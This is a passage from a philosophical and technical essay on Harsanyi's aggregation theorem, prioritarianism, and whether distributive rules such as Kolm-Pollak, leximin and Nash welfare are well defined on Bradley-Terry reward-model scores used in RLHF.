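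Society therefore ranks gambles by the expected value of *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, where *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s vNM utility and every weight *a*ᵢ is positive.

The proof for Ann and Ben begins with two gambles that have the same expected utility for Ann and the same expected utility for Ben. Both people are indifferent between the gambles, so society is too. Society's expected utility therefore depends only on Ann's expected utility *x* and Ben's expected utility *y*, so we can write it as *F*(*x*, *y*). If a coin toss decides between any two gambles, Ann's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities from the two, and the same is true of Ben's and society's. So *F* at the midpoint of two pairs always equals the average of *F* at those pairs, and similar equations hold for other probabilities. Such a function has no curvature, so it must have the form *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y* plus a constant.

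The theorem doesn't determine the weights, since any positive weights give a social ranking that satisfies all three assumptions. The weights also depend on how we scale each person's utilities. If we doubled all of Ann's utilities, we would have to halve her weight to keep the same social ranking, so equal weights mean nothing until we know how her unit compares with Ben's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point and avoids the problem by averaging people's choices instead of their utilities. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which one person's well-being may count for more than another's.

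Harsanyi sketched a different argument in 1953, in which an impartial observer chooses between societies with an equal chance of being anyone in them. The equal chances give each person equal weight, but the observer must already be able to compare being Ann with being Ben. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem doesn't require that comparison, so it provides no way to make it.

### Is a sum of utilities a sum of well-being?

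Sen and Weymark raised an objection that would remain even if we knew the right weights. Suppose that each person's well-being is the square of their vNM utility. A society that adds people's utilities is then adding the square roots of their well-being, which is a prioritarian rule. Harsanyi claimed to have justified utilitarianism, but the vNM theorem doesn't show that *u*, rather than *u*², measures well-being. Sen therefore called Harsanyi's result "primarily a representation theorem". Weymark argued that even summing the utilities is a choice of format, like using the expected-value formula to represent one person's preferences.

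Harsanyi never accepted the distinction between vNM utility and welfare. He replied that if Sen agreed that policy should maximise a sum of vNM utilities, refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but argues that he was right to resist it. In her view, if earlier talk of amounts of well-being was as indeterminate as calling one package "twice as big" as another, Harsanyi could make it precise and then show that utilitarianism was true, and nobody could ask for more. She considers the remaining dispute a trivial one about words.

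Mongin tried to defend Harsanyi without relying on a theory of meaning. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, describe his earlier approach, which starts from direct comparisons between differences in preference. An extra axiom requires these comparisons to agree with a person's choices between even-chance gambles, so that vNM utility measures strength of preference. They consider this question-begging because the axiom comes too close to assuming what Sen denied.

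In their own, less direct argument, they imagine a classical utilitarian who gives each person a welfare number in each certain outcome and ranks these outcomes by their totals. They assume only that a person's welfare numbers and vNM utilities rank the outcomes in the same order. Their key assumption is that the utilitarian can extend the ranking by totals to gambles while satisfying the vNM axioms and respecting unanimous indifference. They prove that the welfare numbers must then be vNM utilities themselves, provided the available outcomes are varied enough.

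Suppose that two people's vNM utilities were the square roots of their welfare. The utilitarian considers welfare levels of (4, 4), (0, 8) and (8, 0) equally good, since each adds up to 8. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must also order them by a weighted sum of vNM utilities. That sum is the same for (0, 8) and (8, 0) only if the weights are equal, but then, with both weights set to 1, it is 4 for (4, 4) and about 2.83 for the other two. Any other curved relation between utility and welfare leads to a similar contradiction.

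The proof is valid, but a critic can use it against utilitarianism. If people are averse to risk in welfare, the key assumption is false, and a utilitarian who adds up welfare must either violate the vNM axioms or overrule unanimous preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi couldn't consistently reject the assumption. They seem right about Harsanyi, but Sen could reject it. Fleurbaey and Mongin also acknowledge that their theorem allows unequal weights, and that some economists find Harsanyi's conditions unappealing in themselves.

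*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) traces the dispute to a similar assumption, that society's attitude to risk must be exactly the same as each individual's. If so, vNM utility coincides with a function that Franz Alt had derived from comparisons between improvements. The paper argues that this requirement is too strong, because someone acting on behalf of society should be more careful than someone acting only for themselves.

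### When well-being is vNM utility

John Broome called the claim that vNM utility measures well-being "Bernoulli's hypothesis". If this is true, one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more expected well-being, and giving priority to the worse off conflicts with unanimous preferences.

Suppose a coin toss leaves Ann at 9 and Ben at 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. The alternative leaves both at 4 for certain. Each expects 4.5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the prioritarian rule favours the certain option, because the sum of square roots is 4 under that option and 3 however the coin lands.

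Such cases arise under every prioritarian rule. Because *g* is strictly concave, putting two people halfway between two levels always gives a higher total than putting one person at each. The total remains higher if we lower both people slightly below the halfway point, even though both then prefer the toss. With the square root, the conflict occurs for any certain level between 2.25 and 4.5. Raising everyone's numbers by 16, which reversed the ranking of these outcomes earlier, narrows the range to 20.25–20.5 but doesn't eliminate it.

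So if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, fixing the zero and unit makes prioritarianism well defined, but a prioritarian must still give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, discusses Broome's version of the theorem, which concerns what is better for people rather than what they prefer. He would give up the principle that a gamble is better overall if it is better for everyone, because he thinks priority weights belong to morality and not to prudence. When Ann considers only her own interests, a unit of well-being counts the same whether she is at 0 or at 9. A moral evaluation gives more weight to the unit at 0, so a gamble can be better for each person without being morally better.

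Matthew Adler also gives up the unanimity principle. His anchoring method makes well-being a positive affine function of vNM utility, so he can't avoid the conflict by measuring well-being differently. He applies priority to people's final levels and ranks gambles by the expected prioritarian total, a view known as ex post prioritarianism. Whichever way the coin lands, one person ends up at 0, and Ann and Ben both favour the toss only because neither knows who it will be. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, whose work Greaves cites, argue that we should decide as we would with full information. We already know that, once the coin has landed, the prioritarian rule will rank the certain option above the result of the toss, so we should choose the certain option now.

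This argument is powerful when a gamble is sure to create a loser, but ex post prioritarianism also rejects some gambles that are not. Suppose heads leaves both people at 9 and tails leaves both at 0. The expected prioritarian total is ½ × 6 = 3, so the rule still favours certainty by 4 to 3. Yet Ann and Ben will end up equally well off, both prefer the gamble, and we don't know in advance that we will regret it.

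Ex ante prioritarianism avoids overruling them by applying *g* to each person's expected well-being. The table compares it with the other views, using the square root as *g* where a rule needs one. In each row, a higher number is better.

| Rule | Ann at 9, Ben at 0 | Toss: one at 9, the other at 0 | Both at 4 | Toss: both at 9 or both at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
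| Ex ante prioritarian | 3 | 4.24 | 4 | 4.24 |
| Sum of the two prioritarian scores | 6 | 7.24 | 8 | 7.24 |
| Expected equal equivalent | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 | 4.5 |

The ex ante rule respects both unanimous preferences. It also favours tossing a coin over giving Ann the 9, and Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the toss is fairer. However, the rule violates the independence axiom. Each possible result of the first toss scores 3, and leaving both people at 4 scores 4, but the toss itself ranks above leaving both at 4. After the coin has landed, an ex ante prioritarian would want to cancel the result and leave both at 4.

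Parfit proposed a hybrid that gives priority both to people with poor prospects and to people who end up badly off. The fourth row shows a version that adds the two scores, but other weightings are possible. The hybrid accounts for the fairness of tossing a coin, but like the ex ante rule it violates independence, and it also goes against Ann and Ben's preference for both gambles.

The last row follows Fleurbaey's (2010) proposal in *Assessing risky social situations*. For each outcome, we find the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then rank gambles by the expected value of that level. For example, leaving one person at 9 and the other at 0 is as good as leaving both at 2.25. This rule overrides people's preferences when the gamble creates inequality and follows them when everyone shares the same fate. Its drawback is that people who aren't affected by a gamble can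 change its ranking. Suppose Ann alone faces an even chance of 9 or 0. If Cara stays at 0, the gamble has a value of 1.13, compared with 1 for giving Ann a guaranteed 4. If Cara stays at 4, the guaranteed option ranks higher, with a value of 4 compared with 3.63 for the gamble.

### A gamble for one child

*Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* (Otsuka, 2015) adapts Nagel's choice between the city and the suburbs so that it affects only one child, who has a 50% chance of developing a severe disability. The suburb would help the child slightly more if he stays healthy than the city would if he becomes disabled. To add numbers, suppose the suburb leaves him at 50 if he is healthy and 18 if he is disabled, and the city leaves him at 40 if he is healthy and 27 if he is disabled.

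The child's expected well-being is 34 in the suburb and 33.5 in the city. The expected square root of well-being is 5.66 in the suburb and 5.76 in the city, so the ex post prioritarian rule selects the city, even though the suburb is the better gamble for the child, who is the only person affected.

Otsuka argues that the right measure of a person's well-being is what that person would prefer if ideally rational and self-interested. Such preferences satisfy sound axioms of expected utility, so choosing the city over the suburb gives the child something he would rationally prefer not to have. No second child has a competing claim that could justify this. Otsuka then has the child's aunt decide, without knowing what the child actually wants, to show that the argument doesn't depend on a parent's special duty to promote a child's interests. He concludes that she may choose the suburb, and that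 prioritarianism cannot accommodate this compelling measure of utility. He thinks a well-known generalisation of vNM theory creates the same problem.

Ex ante prioritarianism isn't vulnerable to this case. With only one person, the option with the higher expected well-being also has the higher *g* of expected well-being, so the view selects the suburb. Parfit's hybrid still selects the city, by 11.55 to 11.49 if we add the two scores. Rabinowicz can reply that morality and prudence differ here too, but this is less convincing when nobody else's interests are at stake. A better reply is that priority is only one moral reason among several, and that what the child would rationally want can outweigh it. This would explain why the aunt may choose the suburb, which is all Otsuka claims.

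### When well-being is something else

Now suppose that Bernoulli's hypothesis is false. The numbers 9, 4 and 0 still measure well-being, but Ann's and Ben's vNM utilities are the square roots of those numbers. The toss that leaves one of them at 0 gives each an expected utility of 1.5, and certainty gives each 2. Both now prefer certainty, and the prioritarian rule also ranks it higher. The sum of vNM utilities equals the sum of the square roots of well-being, so all of Harsanyi's assumptions hold.

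This agreement would break down if Ann and Ben were neutral towards risk in well-being, because they would again prefer the toss. Fleurbaey and Mongin's reasoning about curved relations implies that a prioritarian can keep all of Harsanyi's assumptions only if *g* matches people's attitudes to risk in well-being. The priority given to the worse off would then depend on how cautious people are, not on a moral judgement about distribution.

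People also differ in how cautious they are. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her well-being and Ben's is a third of his, so a level of 9 gives each of them a utility of 3. If Ann is at 4 and Ben is at 0, their total utility is 2, but if Ben is at 4 and Ann is at 0, it is about 1.33. An anonymous rule would treat the two cases as equally good, because the levels of well-being are the same in both. Dietrich notes that one could define prioritarianism more broadly, with a different *g* for each person, and that Cibinel defends a view of this kind.

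Even when everyone is equally cautious, it isn't obvious what makes the rule prioritarian. If we can move either Ann from 0 to 4 or Ben from 4 to 9, a prioritarian says Ben would gain more, 5 rather than 4, but his gain would count half as much as Ann's. A utilitarian who identifies well-being with vNM utility says Ann would gain twice as much as Ben and equal gains count equally. The two agree about every choice, including choices between gambles.

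Broome doubted that we have any notion of how much good something does a person apart from how much that good counts morally. In 1995 the philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen developed this doubt into the objection that prioritarians need a measure of the size of a benefit that is independent of its moral weight. Without such a measure, calling the sum of vNM utilities prioritarian only redescribes Harsanyi's view. The objection doesn't show that no such measure exists, and direct comparisons between improvements, or exchanges of goods like those Suppes and Winet imagined, might provide one. The prioritarian rule would then apply to that measure, and vNM utility would matter only as evidence about people's attitudes to risk.

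### Dietrich's measure of welfare

Dietrich, whose paper appeared in *Economic Theory* in September 2026, tries to obtain an independent measure from preferences between gambles alone. He separates a person's welfare from her attitude to risk in welfare with three working hypotheses:

- Constant attitude to risk: adding the same amount of welfare to every outcome of a gamble adds that amount to the gamble's certain equivalent. If an even chance of 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4.
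- Full range: there are possible situations at every level of welfare, however high or low.
- Normalisation: at some reference situation, such as the poverty line, welfare is 0 and its rate of change is 1.

The hypothesis of constant attitude implies that, with suitable scaling,

*u* = (exp(ρ*W*) − 1)/ρ,

where *W* is welfare and ρ is negative for someone who dislikes risk in welfare. If ρ is 0, *u* equals *W*, as Bernoulli's hypothesis requires. Full range then determines ρ. When ρ is negative, *u* rises towards −1/ρ as welfare increases without limit. If a person's normalised utilities approach a maximum of 10, ρ must therefore be −0.1. Dietrich assumes that utility is unbounded in at least one direction. If it is unbounded in both, ρ is 0.

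With ρ = −0.1 for both people, the toss between 9 and 0 is as good for each as a certain welfare of 3.52, so they prefer 4 for certain. Adding their vNM utilities gives the same result. Apart from a constant and a change of unit, this sum adds −exp(−*W*/10) for each person, which is the Kolm-Pollak rule with λ = 10. Dietrich says that Harsanyi's theorem now supports prioritarianism because, if people are equally averse to risk in welfare, the sum of their vNM utilities is a sum of concave transformations of their welfare. Adding vNM utilities also fixes the value of λ, which Nebel left to ethics, but that value comes from people's attitudes to gambling.

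Dietrich doesn't recommend adding vNM utilities. He thinks attitudes to risk should be irrelevant when no risk is involved, and that measuring welfare by vNM utility tends to favour transfers from people who like risk to people who dislike it. He proposes "risk-impartial utilitarianism", which ranks certain outcomes by total welfare and applies the average person's attitude to risk to gambles over those totals. In the coin example, total welfare is 9 however the coin lands and 8 under the certain option, so this rule selects the toss even though both people prefer certainty. Like ex post prioritarianism, it overrules a unanimous preference, but in the opposite direction.

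The result depends heavily on its hypotheses. Dietrich defends a constant attitude to risk by deriving it from two principles: that preferences are consistent over time, and that they depend on changes in welfare from the person's current situation. Full range is harder to accept. Dietrich applies his method to a standard family of utility functions for wealth, in which a person's aversion to risk is constant relative to her wealth. Welfare is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of wealth to the poverty line, however cautious the person is about money. Someone who always maximises expected wealth gets the same welfare function as someone who avoids nearly every financial risk, and the method classes the first as fond of risk in welfare. It does this because Full range requires her welfare to fall without limit as her wealth approaches zero, although nothing in her choices shows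 that it does.

Normalisation raises the problem of comparing people, because it treats Ann and Ben as equally well off at the poverty line and as gaining equally from a little more wealth there. Dietrich suggests that this may be reasonable if extreme misery affects everyone alike. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) uses a similar convention for vNM utility, chosen so that transfers from rich to poor count as improvements. If everyone's utility curve has a slope of 1 at the poverty line and flattens as wealth rises, an extra pound adds more than 1 to the utility of anyone below the line and less than 1 to that of anyone above it. This favours people with less wealth without applying a prioritarian *g* to their utilities.

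Dietrich accepts that Normalisation is questionable for comparisons between people. Without it, his other hypotheses put each person's welfare on a separate interval scale, as with vNM utility, so neither a utilitarian nor a prioritarian sum is well defined.

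## Is prioritarianism well defined on Bradley-Terry scores?

Prioritarianism isn't well defined on raw Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose Ann scores response X at 4 and response Y at 1, while Ben scores X at 1 and Y at 3. Ann then picks X 95% of the time, and Ben picks Y 88% of the time. Adding 5 to both of Ann's scores leaves her choice probabilities the same but can change which response a prioritarian rule selects.

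| Rule | Ann at 4 and 1 (X, Y) | Ann at 9 and 6 (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 3.00, 2.73: X wins | 4.00, 4.18: Y wins |
| Kolm-Pollak with λ = 2 | −0.74, −0.83: X wins | −0.62, −0.27: Y wins |
| Leximin, lowest score first | (1, 4), (1, 3): X wins | (1, 9), (3, 6): Y wins |
| Plain sum | 5, 4: X wins | 10, 9: X wins |

The plain sum keeps X ahead by 1, but every rule that favours the worse off switches to Y. Once Ann's scores are 9 and 6, Ben has the lower score under either response, so his gain of 2 from Y takes priority over her gain of 3 from X. Yet we have no new evidence that Ben is worse off, because we only moved Ann's zero. Leximin switches when we add any positive amount to her scores, the Kolm-Pollak rule when we add about 0.4, and the square-root rule when we add about 1.8. For any λ, the Kolm-Pollak rule chooses Y if we shift Ann's scores up far enough and X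 if we shift them down far enough.

Such shifts can arise by accident. Suppose the last layer of a reward model adds a constant to every score. The constant cancels out of every comparison, so the comparisons don't determine it, and two people's models may end up with different constants. This is harmless in ordinary training, but Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that any nonlinear transformation of the scores is sensitive to the constant, which can also differ from prompt to prompt. A prioritarian rule could therefore treat Ann as badly off when she asks about tax and well off when she asks about baking, for reasons unrelated to the answers.

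### Giving everyone the same zero

Developers could create a shared zero by choosing a reference response, such as a refusal or the current model's answer, and subtracting each person's score for it from all of that person's scores. Adding 5 to all of Ann's raw scores would not change her centred scores, because her score for the reference would rise by 5 too. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a person's centred score for a response is the natural logarithm of the odds that they pick it over the reference.

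The Kolm-Pollak rule can be used on these scores because it allows negative numbers. With λ = 1, it adds up each person's odds of picking the reference over the response and selects the response with the lowest total. If Ann's and Ben's original scores were already centred, X would win with a total of 0.39, against 0.42 for Y. With λ = 2, the rule adds up the square roots of those odds. A small gain then counts twice as much for someone who picks the response over the reference 50% of the time as for someone who picks it 80% of the time.

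These calculations measure λ in units of choice noise. In defending the rule, Nebel treats λ as a definite amount of well-being, but a fixed number of score points corresponds to a fixed amount of well-being only while η stays the same. Suppose Ann and Ben each score 1 under one response, while Ann scores 0 and Ben scores 2.5 under another. With λ = 2, the first response wins, with a total of −1.21 against −1.29. If both people answer in a hurry and their η halves, their centred scores also halve. The second response then wins, with −1.54 against −1.56, even though each response is as good for each person as before.

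The Atkinson rule further requires positive scores, so everyone must prefer every response to the reference. (The square root also allows a score of 0.) Even then, its ranking can change when the same amount is added to every score, as it did earlier for levels of 9 and 0 against 4 and 4. With the square root, adding anything above about 6.1 favours the unequal outcome, and adding 100 favours it by 20.44 to 20.40. A worse reference raises every score, and the square-root curve is nearly straight far from zero, so the rule approaches the plain sum as the reference gets worse. A developer who used gibberish as the reference would end up close to utilitarianism without having chosen it.

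The Kolm-Pollak ranking survives a change of reference if the old and new references differ in score by the same amount for everyone, but often they won't. Suppose Ann and Ben both score the old reference at 0, and the new one is a refusal, which Ann hates and scores at −5 while Ben doesn't mind it and scores it at 0. The change adds 5 to Ann's centred scores, which gives the last column of the table, where Y wins. Ann's dislike of refusals makes her look better off with every other response and so reduces her priority. She could regain it by pretending to like refusals.

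Unequal η distorts the result further, because it scales each person's distance from the reference by a different amount. Let η be 2 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. In each pair of responses below, Ann and Ben swap utilities, so any anonymous rule applied to the utilities would treat the two responses as equally good.

| Response | Utility relative to the reference (Ann, Ben) | Centred score (Ann, Ben) | Kolm-Pollak total, λ = 2 |
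|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, better for Ben | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | −0.97 |
| First pair, better for Ann | 2, 1 | 4, 0.5 | −0.91 |
| Second pair, better for Ben | −2, −1 | −4, −0.5 | −8.67 |
| Second pair, better for Ann | −1, −2 | −2, −1 | −4.37 |

The Kolm-Pollak rule favors Ann in both pairs. Leximin favors Ben when both people are above the reference, because his noisy answers keep his scores near 0 and make him look worse off. Below the reference, the same noise makes him look better off, so leximin favors Ann. In the extreme case, someone who answers at random has a score of 0 for every response. If everyone else is above the reference, leximin treats that person as the worst off, although no response can raise their score.

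### Badly served or badly off?

Even with equal η, a rule that uses centred scores favours people whom a response serves badly compared with the reference, whether or not they are badly off in life.

There is still a good case for caring about them, because developers control their model's responses but have little control over their users' lives. If the reference is the current model's answer, a negative score means that an update has made things worse for that person, and a concave rule makes it harder to justify such losses by small gains for many others. This would help the low-income students in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example. If an update stops the chatbot from mentioning Pell Grants, those students score below zero, so their loss gets extra weight against the majority's mild preference.

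However, the rule can also favour people who are already doing well. Suppose the current model answers only in English, which Ann reads easily and Ben hardly at all. A bilingual answer is longer, so Ann scores it at −1, while Ben scores it at 2. With λ = 2, a further small gain for Ann counts about 4.5 times as much as the same gain for Ben, even though Ben got far less from the English answer. If Ben is also facing eviction and Ann is rich, a prioritarian would give more weight to Ben's gain.

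Prioritarianism applies its concave function to how well off a person is in an outcome, but a centred score measures how much better the outcome is for that person than the reference response. Using the score as a level of wellbeing assumes that everyone is equally well off with the reference response. Unless we have evidence for that assumption, it is another arbitrary choice of zero. "Priority to the worse served" would be a more accurate name for such a rule, and one could defend it as a way of sharing out improvements.

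A prioritarian who cares about whole lives may not need to transform the scores, because one response usually changes a person's life very little compared with the differences between people's lives. Suppose a point of score is worth a unit of well-being to everyone, and that with the reference response Ann's life is at 100 and Ben's is at 25. The square-root curve is twice as steep at 25 as at 100, so Ben's gains count about twice as much as Ann's whichever response they receive. In the original example, X gives Ann 3 points more than Y and gives Ben 2 points fewer. Ben's loss counts as 4 and Ann's gain as 3, so Y wins. This rule is a weighted sum of scores, so changing either person's Bradley-Terry zero doesn't change how it ranks the responses. The weights would have to come from information about people's lives, which comparisons of responses don't contain.

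### Max-min training

Several training methods aim to protect the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses only the first step of leximin, ranking policies by how well the lowest-scoring group does. To sort raters into groups, its algorithm assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. During training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected score under the current policy and changes the policy to raise that score. The penalty for moving away from the base model is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group scores lowest.

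Neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor this objective sets a common zero for the groups' scores. Suppose Ann and Ben now represent two groups with their original scores, and ignore the penalty. The best policy gives X 40% of the time, which leaves both groups with an expected score of 2.2. Adding 2 or more to the scores of Ann's group makes the best policy always give Y, and subtracting 3 or more makes it always give X. Shifts in between produce every possible mixture, even though the comparisons stay the same.

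Each group's scores are measured in units of that group's own noise, which includes disagreement within the group. If members want different things, their choices partly cancel out and the group's scores lie close together, even if each member has strong preferences.

In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward model made the reviews positive without making them short, while max-min training made them both positive and short. Larger experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated the raters and also judged the results on 50 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against the original Tulu2-7B, judged by each group's preferences.

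| Dataset | Max-min (group A, group B) | Pooled, equal groups (A, B) | Pooled, ten of A for each of B (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5, 60.0 | 56.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5, 56.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.0, 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8, 55.6 | 55.9, 52.6 | 56.0, 45.0 |

The max-min reward models learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that column, group B does 2 to 8 points better with max-min training than with pooled training, compared with 10 to 15 points in the last column. With only 50 prompts, the smaller differences don't mean much. These percentages don't depend on the reward models' zeros, so they are evidence that group B did better with max-min training on these tasks, but not that the algorithm had correctly identified the worst-off group. The general claim that it protects that group doesn't hold if the zeros change. The evaluation compared both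 groups' results with the same original model, and the training could have used a shared reference too.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a group's separate reward model is inaccurate when the group supplies few comparisons. In the paper's film-review experiment, the two groups' results under max-min training became similar only when the minority reached about 20%. The proposed method learns features from everybody's comparisons and then estimates how much weight each group puts on them. The paper tests it on film reviews and on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly step-by-step explanations. The table shows how well the trained models did by the minority's standard.

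| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: max-min, shared features | Mathematics: max-min, shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590, 0.687 | 0.239, 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628, 0.690 | 0.137, 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647, 0.706 | 0.194, 0.293 |
| 15% | – | 0.317, 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673, 0.725 | 0.296, 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, and in mathematics it did slightly worse once the minority reached 15%. Max-min training with the true scores reached 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, and both methods fell well short of it. Each comparison in the table is between two models judged by one group on one scale, so it doesn't depend on how the groups' zeros relate.

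The training objective depends only on the gaps between scores, so it doesn't fix their zero, even though scores in this method are weighted sums of features with no added constant. Adding the same vector to the features of every response would leave all the gaps unchanged but shift each group's scores by an amount that depends on its weights. The unit is uncertain as well, because the simulated raters always chose the response with the higher true score, and their choices therefore gave no direct information about how large the differences were.

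A lemma by Mukherjee and colleagues also can't hold for every choice of zero. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest expected score is the one whose own ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over the responses. Adding 10 to all of that group's scores can make it the highest-scoring group without changing its ideal policy or the policy's entropy. Training for the highest-entropy group would give the same result for any choice of zero, but it would favour whichever group had the weakest or noisiest preferences.

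*MPO* (2025) criticises max-min training as unstable, because it balances competing objectives, and computationally demanding, because it trains several reward models and then runs reinforcement learning. The paper instead proposes a post-processing method for mixing policies. If each group has its own trained policy, the arbitrary constant in that group's scores cancels out during training. The policies then reflect which responses each group prefers, but they contain no level that could show which group is worse off.

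### Nash welfare

Nash welfare ranks outcomes by the product of people's numbers. This is the Atkinson rule with ε = 1, since a higher product means a higher sum of logarithms. Bradley-Terry strengths are exponentials of the scores, so multiplying them gives the same ranking as adding the scores, which is the utilitarian rule. Adding a constant to one person's scores therefore doesn't change the ranking. It can change the ranking if we multiply the scores themselves. Ann's and Ben's original scores give products of 4 for X and 3 for Y, but adding 5 to Ann's scores changes the products to 9 and 18, which reverses the ranking.

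Suppose everyone's scores are centred so that the same reference response is at 0. Unlike the other rules, Nash welfare, which multiplies the scores, then gives a ranking that doesn't depend on anyone's η. A person's η multiplies all of her centred scores, so it changes every product by the same factor. In the first pair of responses with unequal η, both products are 2, so Nash welfare correctly treats the responses as equally good. The rule works only if everyone prefers all the responses to the reference. Like any ranking by products, it also doesn't give priority to whoever is worse off in the prioritarian's sense.

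Bakker and colleagues used this family of rules in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), where a language model wrote statements that people with different views might accept. Reward models predicted each participant's score for every candidate statement. One parameter determined whether the system ranked the candidates by the mean score, the minimum, or something in between, such as the product. The researchers varied this parameter across its full range during training, and later tested with human participants how sensitive the results were to it. Of the three rules, only the mean produces a ranking that doesn't depend on where each participant's zero lies.

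*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example in which pooling fails. Half the population scores A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, ½ and 1. A pooled model can't distinguish the three options. If we keep the two halves separate, Nash welfare and the max-min rule both select B, the compromise. But if we add 1 to all the first half's scores, which changes none of its choices, both rules select C, the option that the first half likes least.

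Zhong and colleagues set the zero by assumption. They model each party's score as a weighted sum of features plus a constant *C*₀, which is the same for everyone and large enough to keep all the scores positive. This gives everyone the same score for a response whose features are all zero, though there may be no such text. They acknowledge that *C*₀ cancels out of every comparison and that different values may lead to different policies. Suppose that, before the constant is added, X gives two parties 9 and 0 and Y gives them 4 each. Nash welfare selects Y when *C*₀ = 10, by 196 to 190, but X when *C*₀ = 100, by 10,900 to 10,816.

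The paper's main results are mathematical guarantees. Its algorithm estimates the parties' scores jointly, then evaluates each policy using the least favourable scores that are plausible given the data. The bound on lost welfare shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons from each party, and more parties help because their data jointly identify the features that matter. These results all depend on the chosen *C*₀. Better data would bring the policy closer to the one that maximises Nash welfare for that constant, but wouldn't show that the constant was right.

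Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, avoid the problem when they train a separate policy for each person, because they judge it by how much it raises that person's expected score above the average for a reference set of responses, and the free constant cancels. For decisions that affect everyone, they also propose feedback in which each rater assigns probabilities to all the candidate answers. If we use the logarithms of these probabilities as scores, the zero is fixed because the probabilities must add up to 1, but its position depends on the list of answers. Someone who divides her probability equally between two answers gives each a score of −0.69. If we add a copy of one answer and she divides her probability equally among the three, each score falls to −1.10, so she appears worse off even though the original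 answers haven't changed.

Rules that favour low scores also give people a reason to misreport. Park and colleagues design charges that make honest reporting each rater's best strategy in their model. Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback. They cite a 2025 paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that people can manipulate several methods of this kind, including the one Zhong and colleagues propose.

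### Concave scores around a reference response

Wang and colleagues deal with the zero directly. They replace each score *r* with

ln σ(*r* − *r*ᵣₑ𝒻),

where *r*ᵣₑ𝒻 is the score of a reference response to the same prompt and σ is the logistic function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this is the logarithm of the chance that a rater prefers the response to the reference. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes *r* and *r*ᵣₑ𝒻 equally, so the transformed score stays the same.

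The curve is strictly concave. An extra point of raw score adds almost a full point to the transformed score when the response is far below the reference, half a point when it is level with the reference, and less than 0.01 points when it is at least 5 points above. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. If the penalty for moving away from the base model has a weight of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the base model's odds of producing the second response rather than the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01.

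Wang and colleagues used the transformation to combine helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but the same formula could combine two people's scores. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time, while Ann prefers a second response to the reference 45% of the time and Ben does so 99% of the time. The two responses have equal total raw scores. The first has the higher total after the transformation, because the chance that both people prefer it to the reference is 81% if their judgements are independent, compared with 45% for the second.

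This prioritarian rule has an unusual shape. Well above the reference, it behaves like the Kolm-Pollak rule with λ = 1. Far below the reference, the curve is nearly straight, so someone at −10 gets hardly any more priority than someone at −5. Choice noise again sets the unit, so if raters became twice as consistent, the curve would bend over half the range of utility.

The experiments used Anthropic's collections of about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on half of each collection and used the other half when training a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The reference for harmlessness was a variation on "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses to each prompt. When the researchers trained for one property at a time, models trained on the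 transformed scores won more comparisons than models trained on raw scores at every distance from the base model, according to two AI judges. Using the transformed scores also reduced two habits that the reward models scored too highly, answering in lists and telling people to consult a professional.

A further test tried the two parts of the method separately. Subtracting the reference without the curve made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the curve with a reference score of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the arbitrary constant in the scores and partly to the difficulty of knowing whether 0 is too high or too low a standard. This is some evidence that an arbitrary zero causes trouble in practice as well as in invented examples.

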